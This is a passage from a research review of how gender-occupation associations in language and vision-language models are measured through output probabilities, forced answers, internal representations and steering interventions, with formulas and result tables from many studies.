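The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each stage and each occupation affected the odds of a female character, leaving out stories labelled "neither". Relative to the pretrained model, the odds ratios were 2.31 for SFT (95 percent confidence interval 1.72 to 3.11), 2.77 for DPO (1.65 to 4.65) and 3.14 for RLVR (2.14 to 4.62). All three are clearly above 1, but the increases from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RLVR are less certain because the intervals overlap widely.

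An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a share of 50 percent to 76 percent, but a share of 5 percent only to 14 percent and a share of 90 percent only to 97 percent. Jobs near either end therefore seem to move less even when the odds change equally for all. This effect does not fully explain the unequal changes in the older OLMo model, where the odds themselves rose about three times as much in the sciences as in construction.

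Differences between occupations in OLMo 3 were much larger than differences between stages. With "artist" set to 1, the odds of a female character were:

- 8.21 for secretary, 7.40 for nurse and 2.29 for teacher
- 1.10 for doctor, 0.89 for gardener, 0.84 for scientist and 0.63 for professor
- 0.42 for author, 0.38 for chef, 0.23 for engineer, 0.19 for entrepreneur and 0.14 for programmer
- 0.016 for mechanic and 0.006 for carpenter

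The odds for a secretary are more than a thousand times those for a carpenter, so tripling the odds for every job leaves the stereotypes largely in place. The list is also good evidence that the associations in the output are graded. The jobs from "teacher" to "programmer" form a fairly continuous series, with no break between a female group and a male one, although there is a wide gap between "programmer" and "mechanic".

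However, the regression can't show whether training compressed the scale, because it has terms for each stage and each occupation but none for combinations of the two. It therefore gives one average effect of SFT, a 2.31-fold increase in the odds, even if the odds rose much less for carpenters than for nurses. The evidence that stereotypes persisted comes from the shares for each job at each stage, where the most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters.

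The training data again does not account for the shift. In the roughly 2.1 million examples used for SFT, female terms were only 7.7 percent more frequent than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. The prompts may have contributed, because they included an instruction to fill in missing details, with name, gender and ethnicity as examples, which encourages a deliberate choice of gender. The prompts for the pretrained model were also worded differently from those for the later models, so its comparison with the SFT model reflects a change of prompt as well as training.

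Saying that the worker had a university degree doubled the odds of a female character (odds ratio 2.03), almost as large an effect as SFT. A score for "nurse" or "engineer" therefore depends on other details about the person in the prompt, as well as on the job.

Adding terms for each combination of stage and occupation to the regression would test for compression directly. This test would work best for occupations in the middle of the range. With 160 stories per occupation at each stage, a model whose carpenters were 1 percent women would produce only one or two stories with a female carpenter, too few to tell whether the odds had doubled or tripled.

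## Output studies: graded probabilities and forced choices

The OLMo studies counted women and men in finished stories. Researchers can also record the probabilities a model gives words such as "she" and "he" before it produces either one. Because these probabilities vary by degree, the same model can look graded when researchers record them and binary when they record only a one-word answer.

### Log-probability scores

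BERT fills gaps in sentences, so a simple test is to leave a blank before "is a programmer" and compare the probabilities of "she" and "he". Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, introduced the comparison with a hidden job that *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* later used. With positive values meaning female, a job's score is the difference between the two pronouns:

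$$S(\text{job})=\ln\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{job visible})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{job hidden})}-\ln\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{job visible})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{job hidden})}$$

In an invented example, a model gives "she" a probability of 0.3 with the job visible and 0.2 with it hidden, and gives "he" 0.6 and 0.5. The score is ln 1.5 − ln 1.2, or about +0.22. The job counts as female-leaning, even though "he" is twice as likely as "she" when the job is visible, because revealing the job raises the probability of "she" by half and that of "he" by a fifth.

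For a single sentence pattern, the two probabilities with the job hidden are the same for every job, so the correction only shifts all the jobs' scores by the same amount.

Kurita and colleagues scored job titles from the 1,000 best-paid entries in a Maryland county's salary records, and 88.5 percent leaned male. Much of this may reflect a general male lean in the scores, because 80.0 percent of adjectives for good traits and 78.9 percent of those for bad traits leaned male too. The correction also works badly for rare words. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) describes a similar method that failed because tiny probabilities in the denominator inflated the scores. "She" and "he" are common enough to avoid this problem, but a neopronoun such as "xe" may not be.

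GPT models continue a text instead of filling a gap. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers used openings such as "The nurse was a" and compared the probabilities of female words ("woman", "female") and male words ("man", "male") as the continuation. They averaged the log ratio over 388 occupations:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(\text{female words}\mid\text{job } j)}{P(\text{male words}\mid\text{job } j)}$$

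The average was −1.11, and 83 percent of the occupations leaned male. If the logarithms are natural, female words were typically about a third as likely as male ones. Adding "competent" before the job lowered the average to −2.14, making female words about an eighth as likely, while "incompetent" left it almost unchanged at −1.15. Megatron-Turing NLG, a later model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, averaged −0.77, or a little under half as likely, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

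Both figures are now out of date, and they were always hard to compare. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, shows that the measured bias depends on the sentence and the list of gender words. The measured bias was substantially lower when the list contained only "male" and "female" than when it was longer.

An average also gives little information about individual jobs. If half the jobs score +2 and half −2, the average is zero, even though every job is strongly skewed. The Gopher researchers therefore also averaged the absolute values. Neither average shows whether jobs fill the range between the poles; for that, we need each job's score.

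### What a ratio leaves out

Suppose two models continue the same sentence about a job with these invented probabilities:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Male words | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Female words | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| All other words | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Log ratio, female to male | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Female share of gendered words | 33% | 33% |
| Difference, male minus female | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Model A nearly always states a gender and Model B almost never does, but they have the same log ratio because it leaves out the probability assigned to neutral words such as "person". The next-word test in *Bias in Language Models* (2024) has the same limitation, because it rescales the male and female probabilities to add up to one.

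*Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) reports "genderedness", the share of returned words that are gendered, separately from the balance between female and male words. This distinguishes a model with a genderedness of 90 percent from one with 3 percent, even if both have the same balance. Low genderedness doesn't always indicate neutrality, because a test of one word can miss a gendered word that comes next. For example, a model may continue "The nurse was a" with "kind woman".

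### Strength and count in UnQover

Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, tested question-answering models on questions with no correct answer. One example says that Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer and asks which of them was a hunter. Nothing in the text favours either name, so a consistent preference indicates an association.

The raw probabilities were misleading. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, Gerald's probability was 0.26 when his name came first and 0.54 when it came second. The models also tended to give similar answers when the question asked who could *never* be a hunter. To cancel both effects, Li and colleagues averaged each name's probability over the two orders and subtracted the same average for the negated question:

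$$B(x)=\tfrac12\big[P_{1}(x)+P_{2}(x)\big]-\tfrac12\big[\bar P_{1}(x)+\bar P_{2}(x)\big],\qquad C=\tfrac12\big[B(x_1)-B(x_2)\big]$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities in the two orders, and the bars mark the negated question. Gerald's $B$ is about 0.16 and Jennifer's is −0.15, so $C$ is about 0.16 in Gerald's favour. Li and colleagues give 0.31, apparently without the final halving. If we looked only at the version with Gerald first, Jennifer would appear to be the preferred hunter.

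They then summarised each job in two ways. The strength score averages $C$ over pairs of names and sentence patterns. The count replaces each $C$ with +1 or −1, depending on which gender it favours, and averages those. If every comparison favours the female name by 0.01, the strength is 0.01 but the count is 1. The table gives results for models fine-tuned on SQuAD, with positive values favouring female names.

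| Model | Job | Strength | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | nurse | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | nurse | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| RoBERTa-base | nurse | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa-base | babysitter | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa-large | nurse | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa-large | babysitter | 0.35 | 1.00 |

"Babysitter" and "nurse" were the two most female of 70 occupations in both RoBERTa models. A count of 0.69 means that female names won about 85 percent of the comparisons, if there were no ties. The two BERT models have the same count for "nurse" but different strengths, so a test that recorded only the winner would give them the same score. The count still helps to check that a few extreme comparisons don't explain the average.

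DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, shows the zero-point problem again. Its most female-leaning job, "model", had a strength of −0.01, so every job leaned at least slightly male. The jobs nearest the female end still resembled those in the other models.

Li and colleagues used differences in probability instead of ratios. They reasoned that if a model gives one name 0.01 and the other 0.1, rescaling these to 0.09 and 0.9 makes the model look extremely biased even though it gave both names low probabilities. Their score would therefore distinguish Model A from Model B. However, a low strength can mean either a weak association or low probabilities for both names.

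### Measurements from 2025

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, measured seven models of the BERT type with 60 occupations and 51 sentence patterns. For each job, they averaged the log ratio of the male to the female term over the sentences, then averaged the absolute values over the jobs:

$$\text{MALoR}=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}\left|\frac{1}{51}\sum_{i=1}^{51}\log_2\frac{P(\text{male term})_{ij}}{P(\text{female term})_{ij}}\right|$$

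The score uses a base-2 logarithm, so a score of 1 means that one term is typically twice as likely as the other. For "he" and "she", BERT-base scored 1.27 (a factor of 2.4) and BERT-large 1.98 (a factor of 3.9). ALBERT-large scored 0.25 for "he" and "she" but 2.26 for "his" and "her", so whether the model looked biased depended largely on which pronouns were tested.

MALoR does not correct for a general preference for one pronoun. A model that made "his" 4.8 times as likely as "her" for every job would score 2.26, even though it would not distinguish "nurse" from "engineer". Like Thaler and colleagues' bias score, MALoR also ignores which gender is more likely.

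Hossain and colleagues then continued training the BERT models on news sentences paired with gender-swapped copies. BERT-base's average score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and the lower score corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 percent between the two probabilities. The score averages absolute values, which can't cancel out, so an average this low means that nearly all the jobs moved close to even and the differences between jobs shrank too. However, the researchers chose training sentences containing the same 60 occupation words they tested, so the result may not extend to other jobs.

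A different concern is how much scores depend on the wording of the sentence. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, addressed it with a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effect of interest from variation between groups of measurements:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta\cdot\text{gender}+u_{\text{sentence pattern}}+v_{\text{job}}+\varepsilon$$

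Here $y$ is the corrected log-probability score of a person word, $\beta$ is the gap between female and male person words, and $u$ and $v$ let some sentence patterns and jobs score higher than others. Sentences that are more probable under the model get more weight.

Shrestha and colleagues applied this to the professions from *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*. The gap, where positive values mean female, was −1.00 for mostly male jobs, −0.41 for balanced ones and +0.83 for mostly female ones. Only the last figure differs much from the original, which was +1.18. Gender accounted for 50 percent of the variation in scores among mostly male jobs, 13 percent among balanced ones and 24 percent among mostly female ones. Most of the variation for jobs like "nurse" therefore came from something other than gender, and a score from a single sentence is unreliable.

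Their own tests of personality and character words show the same thing. In BERT-large, the gap for words about empathy was 2.49 with patterns such as "my father is a cautious person" but 0.07 with patterns containing the word "personality". The ALBERT models showed no bias between female and male words on these traits, but showed some against neopronouns.

The regression has a weakness here, because it lets the average score vary between sentence patterns but keeps the gender gap fixed. It also estimates only one gap for each group of jobs. A separate gap for each job would allow a direct test of grading, because the regression could then estimate how much jobs differ after allowing for noise from the wording.

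### From a tendency to one answer

When a model has to answer "she" or "he", the rule for choosing the word can hide how probable each word was. Suppose the probability of "she" is 0.95 for one job, 0.55 for another and 0.45 for a third. If the program always outputs the more likely word, the first two jobs both get "she" and the third gets "he". Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities would reveal the differences, but only across many answers.

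Most chat programs have a setting between these extremes, called temperature. With two possible words, a temperature of $T$ changes a probability $p$ to:

$$p_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

At a temperature of 0.2, a probability of 0.95 becomes more than 0.999, 0.55 becomes 0.73, and 0.45 becomes 0.27. The gap between the two jobs near the middle grows from 0.10 to 0.46, although the model's associations haven't changed.

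*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four chat models on sentences with two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun. The models were 6.8 times as likely to choose a stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times as likely to choose a stereotypically male one when it was male. When asked the same question three times, they gave the same answer each time in 90 percent of cases, so repeating a question may add little information.

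Sampled text again shows graded associations, as it did in the OLMo 3 stories. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) had GPT-2 name jobs for women and men, then calculated the share of each gender for every job. "Babysitter", "maid" and "social worker" leaned female, and only "writer", "reporter" and "sales representative" were near neutral.

Letting a model decline to answer can change the result again. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on the link between Chilean surnames and social class, not gender. When the models had to divide 100 points between levels of status, seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. When they could answer that a surname was not enough information, four declined every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status for all the elite surnames and declined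 for all the others. Those answers alone would look like a binary association.

### Ambiguous images, neutral descriptions and male guesses

The most detailed comparison of open answers, forced answers and internal scores comes from a study of models that process images. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, from May 2026, tests four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers generated 60 images of people with hidden or missing faces, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender.

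Three of the models almost never mentioned a gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. LLaVA sometimes did, calling 80 percent of the delivery drivers and 57 percent of the cleaners male. The researchers then asked the models, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows the percentage of images that received the answer "female", beside the percentage of women in the US workforce.

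| Occupation | Workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 37 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 15 | 17 | 12 | 18 |
| Librarian | 84.9 | 37 | 48 | 22 | 23 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 67 | 65 | 42 | 53 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 17 |
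| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 60 | 53 | 27 | 47 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 88 | 80 | 60 | 88 |

The guesses leaned heavily male, but the share of female answers was graded across occupations. Among the mostly female occupations, Qwen2-VL's share ranged from 2 to 88 percent. Each image received only one answer, so this gradation comes from differences between images. The shares also match the gender makeup of the workforce poorly. Qwen2-VL guessed "female" three times as often for pilots as for hairdressers, so details of the pictures probably mattered as well as the occupation.

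The researchers introduced the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) to compare the guesses with the models' hidden states. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and computes a hidden state for each. LALS maps each patch's hidden state into the space of the model's word vectors and finds the 20 nearest entries in a balanced collection of female and male terms. The patch's score is the average over these entries, with female terms counted as +1 and male terms as −1, so a patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores +0.4. The image's score is the average over the 5 percent of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

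LALS passed several basic checks. Images without people scored close to zero, and randomly relabelling the terms removed 98 percent of the signal. But LALS measures the proportion of neighbours of each gender and ignores their distance, so a patch would get the maximum score even if its 20 female terms were barely closer than the male ones. Selecting the strongest patches also pushes results away from the middle, so LALS is weak evidence about whether associations are binary or graded.

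The researchers sorted occupations by two measures, the gender LALS leaned toward in the middle layers and the gender of most forced answers, pooled across the models. Firefighters and construction workers were male by both measures, and nurses and makeup artists were female by both. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female by LALS but mostly received the answer "male". No occupation showed the opposite mismatch.

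The matching and mismatched groups are not sharply separated. Averaged over the four models, 57 percent of the answers for nurses were female, compared with 47 percent for preschool teachers, and this ten-point difference puts the two occupations in different groups.

The mid-layer scores were graded too. For nurses and makeup artists, the normalised score peaked at 50 to 80 percent of the female maximum and was still clearly female at the final layer. For the mismatched occupations, it peaked at only about 25 to 40 percent and then collapsed, in several cases crossing to the male side. Male scores persisted or grew. The models may suppress female associations, as the title suggests, or their answers may depend on a graded signal with a cutoff so far toward the female side that only strong female signals produce "female". The late collapse fits suppression better, but both explanations would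 turn a moderate female lean into a male answer.

Further experiments help to locate the effect:

- Changing the colour of one item of clothing moved the internal score by degrees. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones.
- The base version of Qwen2-VL, without instruction tuning, showed the same late decline in a milder form. Pretraining therefore seems to create the asymmetry and later training to amplify it.
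- With the occupation name as text and no image, the female signal for "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew in the late layers. The collapse is specific to images, so it is not evidence that text models hide a female association for these words.

The researchers also removed a gender direction from the hidden states of the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. This cut the share of female answers for nurses from 65 to 30 percent, and for preschool teachers from 60 to 40 percent. Adding a female direction taken from images changed male answers to female ones, while adding a random direction of the same size did not. The internal signal therefore appears to influence the answer, but the removal test used only 20 images per occupation, so the smaller drop for librarians, from 50 to 40 percent, amounts to two images.

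The main uncertainty is that an image generator may, by default, give faceless figures a typically male build. The researchers repeated the test with real photographs, but only for construction workers and nurses, with ten images per condition. The layer-by-layer scores for the photographs correlated closely with those for the generated images for construction workers (0.90) and less clearly for nurses (0.64, not statistically significant).

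### Where a male default might come from

Guilbeault and Desikan suggest one possible source of the male default. Besides comparing word vectors, they collected about 11.3 million Google images for some 40,000 concepts and used a vision-language model to label the people in them. The more abstract the concept, the more likely its images were to contain people, and the more likely those people were to be men. Because men are over-represented in online images, using people to illustrate abstract ideas gives those ideas a male association.

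The pattern also appeared in outputs when people and language models named three things that came to mind after a given word. More abstract words led to more male-associated responses, although the task didn't mention gender. A model may therefore produce a male association even when no question forces it to choose a gender.

These results concern concepts rather than guesses about a worker whose gender is unknown. In word vectors, the link between masculinity and concreteness is also weaker for single words (average correlation −0.085) than for phrases (−0.252). Most job titles in these studies are single words, for which the correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. The surplus of men in online images is a more plausible influence on guesses about faceless figures, though *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* cautions that frequency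 alone doesn't easily explain a male default across so many occupations.

Not all models default to male. Gadhia and colleagues compared the pretrained OLMo 3 with US labour statistics for 84 candidate occupations, and the model's implied share of women was higher than the statistics in nearly all of them. A default can differ between models and tasks even if the order of occupations is similar, which is another reason to report it separately from the differences between occupations.

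### Do internal scores predict behaviour in applications?

Many researchers have measured bias in word vectors, assuming it predicts harm in the programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this across hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained static vectors with word2vec and fastText, and increased or reduced the bias by changing the balance of stereotypical sentences in the training text or by moving the finished vectors. For each set of vectors, they computed WEAT scores and trained an application.

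One application was coreference resolution, which means working out which person a word refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may link "she" to the nurse instead of the farmer. The other was hate speech detection in English and Spanish. The researchers measured how much precision and recall differed between groups.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation with WEAT that held across tasks, languages and types of vector. Coreference showed a moderate positive correlation with word2vec vectors but none with fastText vectors. For English hate speech detection, recall correlated positively with WEAT when they changed the finished vectors and negatively when they changed the training text. They concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing.

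Later work suggests that part of the mismatch arose because the bias metrics and the application tests used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests. Correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference program's accuracy score (F1) differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so a good internal score didn't guarantee fair behaviour.

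For transformers, whether internal bias measures correlate with bias in applications depends on the measure and the data. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several internal measures with bias in predicting occupations from biographies, and found strong correlations for some and weak ones for others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined the strong correlations that Orgad and colleagues had found. It showed that an internal score measured on a different dataset from the application explained only 2.5 percent of the variance in application bias. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) reports no correlation between internal and application measures. An and colleagues found more agreement by comparing the two for each occupation within a model, although their internal measure did not detect the bias for "nurse".

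Abdullah X's test of surnames extends the question to decisions by newer models. Eight models scored candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with profiles that were identical except for the surname. For five of the models, the difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association in the forced-choice test, at 62 points, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. Across models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20 and not statistically significant, though eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. The profiles also contained explicit evidence about each candidate, so a stereotype was less likely to affect the result than with a faceless image or a sentence that mentions only a job.

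## Intervention studies: whether models use a graded gender feature

The hidden state of "nurse" might have a high value on the gender axis only because other facts about nursing overlap with that axis, while the model's choice between "she" and "he" depends on something else. Researchers can test this by changing the value while the model runs, leaving the rest of the hidden state alone, and checking whether the output changes.

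### Changing a value instead of reading it

The most common method, steering, adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h'=h+c\,v$$

If $v$ points toward the female end of the gender axis, a positive $c$ should make "she" more likely and a negative $c$ less likely. Any large intervention can disturb a model, so researchers also need to test random vectors of the same length, as *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* does.

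The size of the intervention also matters. When Van Koevering and Field steered Llama toward the writing style that linguists associate with women, a small intervention produced coherent text with more hedging, but large ones produced incoherent text. We can learn little about how a model processes ordinary sentences from a hidden state far outside the normal range.

Steering a model toward one gender may change its word preferences without removing the original gender from its hidden states. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that adding a gender direction in Llama-2-7B made words of the target gender more likely than words of the original gender in 92.6 percent of cases. New probes trained on the steered hidden states still recovered the original gender with 99.3 percent accuracy, up from 78.1 percent before steering. The steering probably moved the female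 and male examples past each other, so that the two groups ended up further apart than before. A nonlinear method in the same paper changed the preference in 99.2 percent of cases and reduced the probes' accuracy to 63.3 percent, but it also made the person's profession harder to recover.

### A gender vector weighted by the model's own answers

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, built a gender direction without labelling any examples by hand. They gave eight open chat and instruction-tuned models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence described. Each prompt $x$ received a score from the model's own output probabilities:

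$$s_x=P_x(\text{female words})-P_x(\text{male words})$$

Prompts above 0.05 formed the female set, prompts below −0.05 the male set, and the rest the neutral set. The next step averages the hidden states $h_x$ in the female set $F$, measured from the average neutral hidden state $\bar h_o$:

$$v_F=\frac{\sum_{x\in F}s_x\,(h_x-\bar h_o)}{\sum_{x\in F}s_x}$$

A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. Cyberey and colleagues computed the male average $v_M$ in the same way, scaled both averages to length one and subtracted the male average from the female one. They repeated this at every layer and, leaving out the last few, chose the one where the sign of the projection most reliably matched the sign of the score.

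To steer, they changed each hidden state in proportion to its own projection. If $v$ has length one:

$$h'=h+\lambda\,(h\cdot v)\,v,\qquad h'\cdot v=(1+\lambda)\,(h\cdot v)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to −1 removes the projection, much like deleting a gender direction in probe studies. Setting it to −2 reverses the projection's sign, so a prompt at +0.6 moves to −0.6 and one at +0.1 moves to −0.1.

The table shows the correlation between projections and scores on separate prompts. It also shows the typical size (root mean square) of the scores before and after removal, where 1 would mean complete certainty about one gender on every prompt.

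| Model | Correlation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The direction clearly affects the answers, but a stronger correlation did not always mean a larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B lost about half of its original score with a correlation of 0.98, while Qwen-7B lost three-quarters with a correlation of 0.88.

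Cyberey and colleagues call the scores a measure of bias, but about half of the sentences kept words that explicitly indicate a gender. A score near zero after steering therefore means that Mistral-Nemo could no longer output the gender even of people the text called women or men.

The high correlations are also weak evidence that the gender feature is graded. In most of the models, the scores had three peaks, near −1, 0 and +1. Three peaks are expected when the sentences are a mixture of female, male and neutral and the question asks for the gender. Separating these groups would be enough to produce a high correlation, as with the correlations between word vectors and workforce shares.

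A test with pronouns is more informative. Cyberey and colleagues had Qwen-1.8B choose a female, male or neutral pronoun to complete sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. Projections onto the gender direction correlated at 0.82 with the pronoun scores, although the direction came from a different task. Most sentences had projections on the female side even when the model preferred "he", so removing the projection had too little effect on male-leaning sentences. Steering worked better after the researchers moved the zero point to the average projection of a third of the test sentences. With $\lambda$ at −2, the plot of scores became a mirror image of the original.

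The strength of the new preference varied with the strength of the old one, which suggests a graded influence. If only the sign mattered, weakly and strongly female sentences would have shifted to similar male scores.

First names showed a similar gradation in Qwen-1.8B. When the researchers asked the model what a named person does for work in a given industry, feminine names had positive projections, masculine names had negative ones and gender-neutral names were usually closest to zero. Steering made the model answer "nurse", "doctor" or "software engineer" at more similar rates for feminine and masculine names.

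However, these tests used Qwen-1.8B, the only model whose scores on the original task had a single peak. The mirror image might not appear in models whose answers fall into three groups.

### GRADIEND: one number from female and male cases

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) look for gender in a model's gradients instead of its hidden states. A gradient contains one number for each weight, showing how a small change to that weight would affect the error on a prediction. They hid the pronoun in sentences such as one about Alice explaining a vision "as best she could", then computed one gradient for the pronoun that fits the name, "she", and one for the alternative, "he". Subtracting the second from the first cancels changes that would help with both pronouns and leaves mostly those related to gender.

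A small network then learns to predict this difference from the "she" gradient alone, passing all the information through a single number $z$. For sentences about men, the roles of the pronouns are reversed. If $G_{\text{fit}}$ and $G_{\text{alt}}$ are the gradients for the fitting and alternative pronouns:

$$z=\tanh(w_e\cdot G_{\text{fit}}+b_e),\qquad z\,w_d+b_d\approx G_{\text{fit}}-G_{\text{alt}}$$

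The small network learns the weights $w_e$ and $w_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$. The tanh function keeps $z$ between −1 and +1 and compresses large values, turning 2 into 0.96 and 4 into 0.999. As a result, $z$ can look more binary than the input to tanh, just as the probabilities of a two-label probe can look more binary than the quantity they are computed from.

In all seven models tested, from BERT to Llama-3.2-3B, "she" and "he" received values near opposite ends of the scale. Drechsel and Herbold then hid words unrelated to gender, which the small network had not been trained on. These words mostly received values near zero, though less reliably in the BERT models than in GPT-2. Drechsel and Herbold conclude that the feature is "polar" rather than binary.

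That conclusion is reasonable if "polar" means a line with two ends and a neutral point, but the test doesn't show that any word belongs between the neutral point and either end. A word unrelated to gender should have a value near zero because its gradient should have little in common with the she/he difference. The test did not include words such as "librarian", for which a value of +0.3 would mean a weak female association.

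A gradient can also be small because the model already confidently predicts the right word. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), which applies the method to German articles, found gradients for correct articles so close to zero that training became unstable. It uses the gradients for wrong articles as input instead.

The same small network can change a model permanently. Drechsel and Herbold add its output to the model's weights $W$, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$:

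$$W'=W+\alpha z\,w_d+\alpha\,b_d$$

The experiment combined 15 values of $z$ with 16 step sizes. In BERT-base, the probabilities of "she" and "he" moved in opposite directions across this grid. Some settings balanced the two with little damage to the model's general ability, though large steps did more damage.

The results were almost symmetrical when both $z$ and $\alpha$ changed sign, because this leaves $\alpha z$ the same and changes only the term $\alpha b_d$. The symmetry is therefore not evidence that female and male are mirror images in BERT.

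Drechsel and Herbold leave open whether the method works for continuous features. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) partly answers this using positive and negative words. Although training used only two classes, "late", "sick" and "tired" received less negative values than other negative words, so a feature trained on two labels can take graded values. Drechsel and Herbold also found links between English "he" and "she" and German grammatical gender. They treat these links as hypotheses because the paper has no control comparisons.

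### Different features for reading and steering

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, published in September, compared ways of building a feature across ten models and 15 tasks, including gender. They built features from hidden states, gradients with respect to hidden states, and gradients with respect to weights. For each, they either averaged the differences between paired examples or trained a one-number network as in GRADIEND.

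Features built from hidden states were best at detecting a property, while those built from gradients were best at changing the output. The effect on the output was how far a feature could raise or lower the probability of the target word while keeping general language performance at no less than 99 percent of its original level. With simple averaging, gradients with respect to hidden states had about twice the effect of the hidden states themselves, so the advantage does not depend on editing the weights.

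This may be partly because an intervention has to act before the model chooses the pronoun. When the female and male versions of a text open with the same words, their hidden states differ only after "she" or "he" has appeared. An axis built from the hidden states of group terms may therefore work well for placing "nurse" but poorly for changing what the model writes next. If steering along such an axis fails, the model may still use gender information encoded in another direction.

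The comparison also included separate features for "female" and "male", which generally worked about as well as a single axis between them, with some exceptions. Researchers can therefore steer a model without assuming that the two genders are opposite ends of a line.

Whether steering works as a graded gender control can depend on where in the model it is applied. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied search models that score how well a document matches a query. They steered 100 documents at 41 strengths, from −5 to +5. In the late attention layers, positive values favoured documents with female wording and negative values favoured male wording. In the input vectors, steering either way shrank the difference between the two, so the direction did not act as a scale from male to female there. The researchers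 suggest that the shrinkage could be a real neutralising effect or just noise.

### Whether "nurse" and "woman" share a mechanism

Using "she" for a queen follows from the word's meaning, but using it for a nurse relies on a stereotype. If separate parts of a model handled meaning and stereotype, researchers could remove the stereotype and leave the meaning of "queen" intact. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to do this in two BERT models and ELECTRA, a related model.

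They first measured how much revealing a noun changed the log ratio between female and male pronouns. The table shows averages over the three models, with the signs reversed so that positive means female.

| Word | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| policewoman | group term | +2.36 |
| housekeeper | occupation word | +2.01 |
| nurse | occupation word | +1.84 |
| maid | group term | +1.79 |
| receptionist | occupation word | +1.60 |
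| nun | group term | +1.35 |
| hairdresser | occupation word | +0.47 |
| librarian | occupation word | +0.28 |
| carpenter | occupation word | −0.87 |
| prince | group term | −0.87 |
| king | group term | −0.94 |

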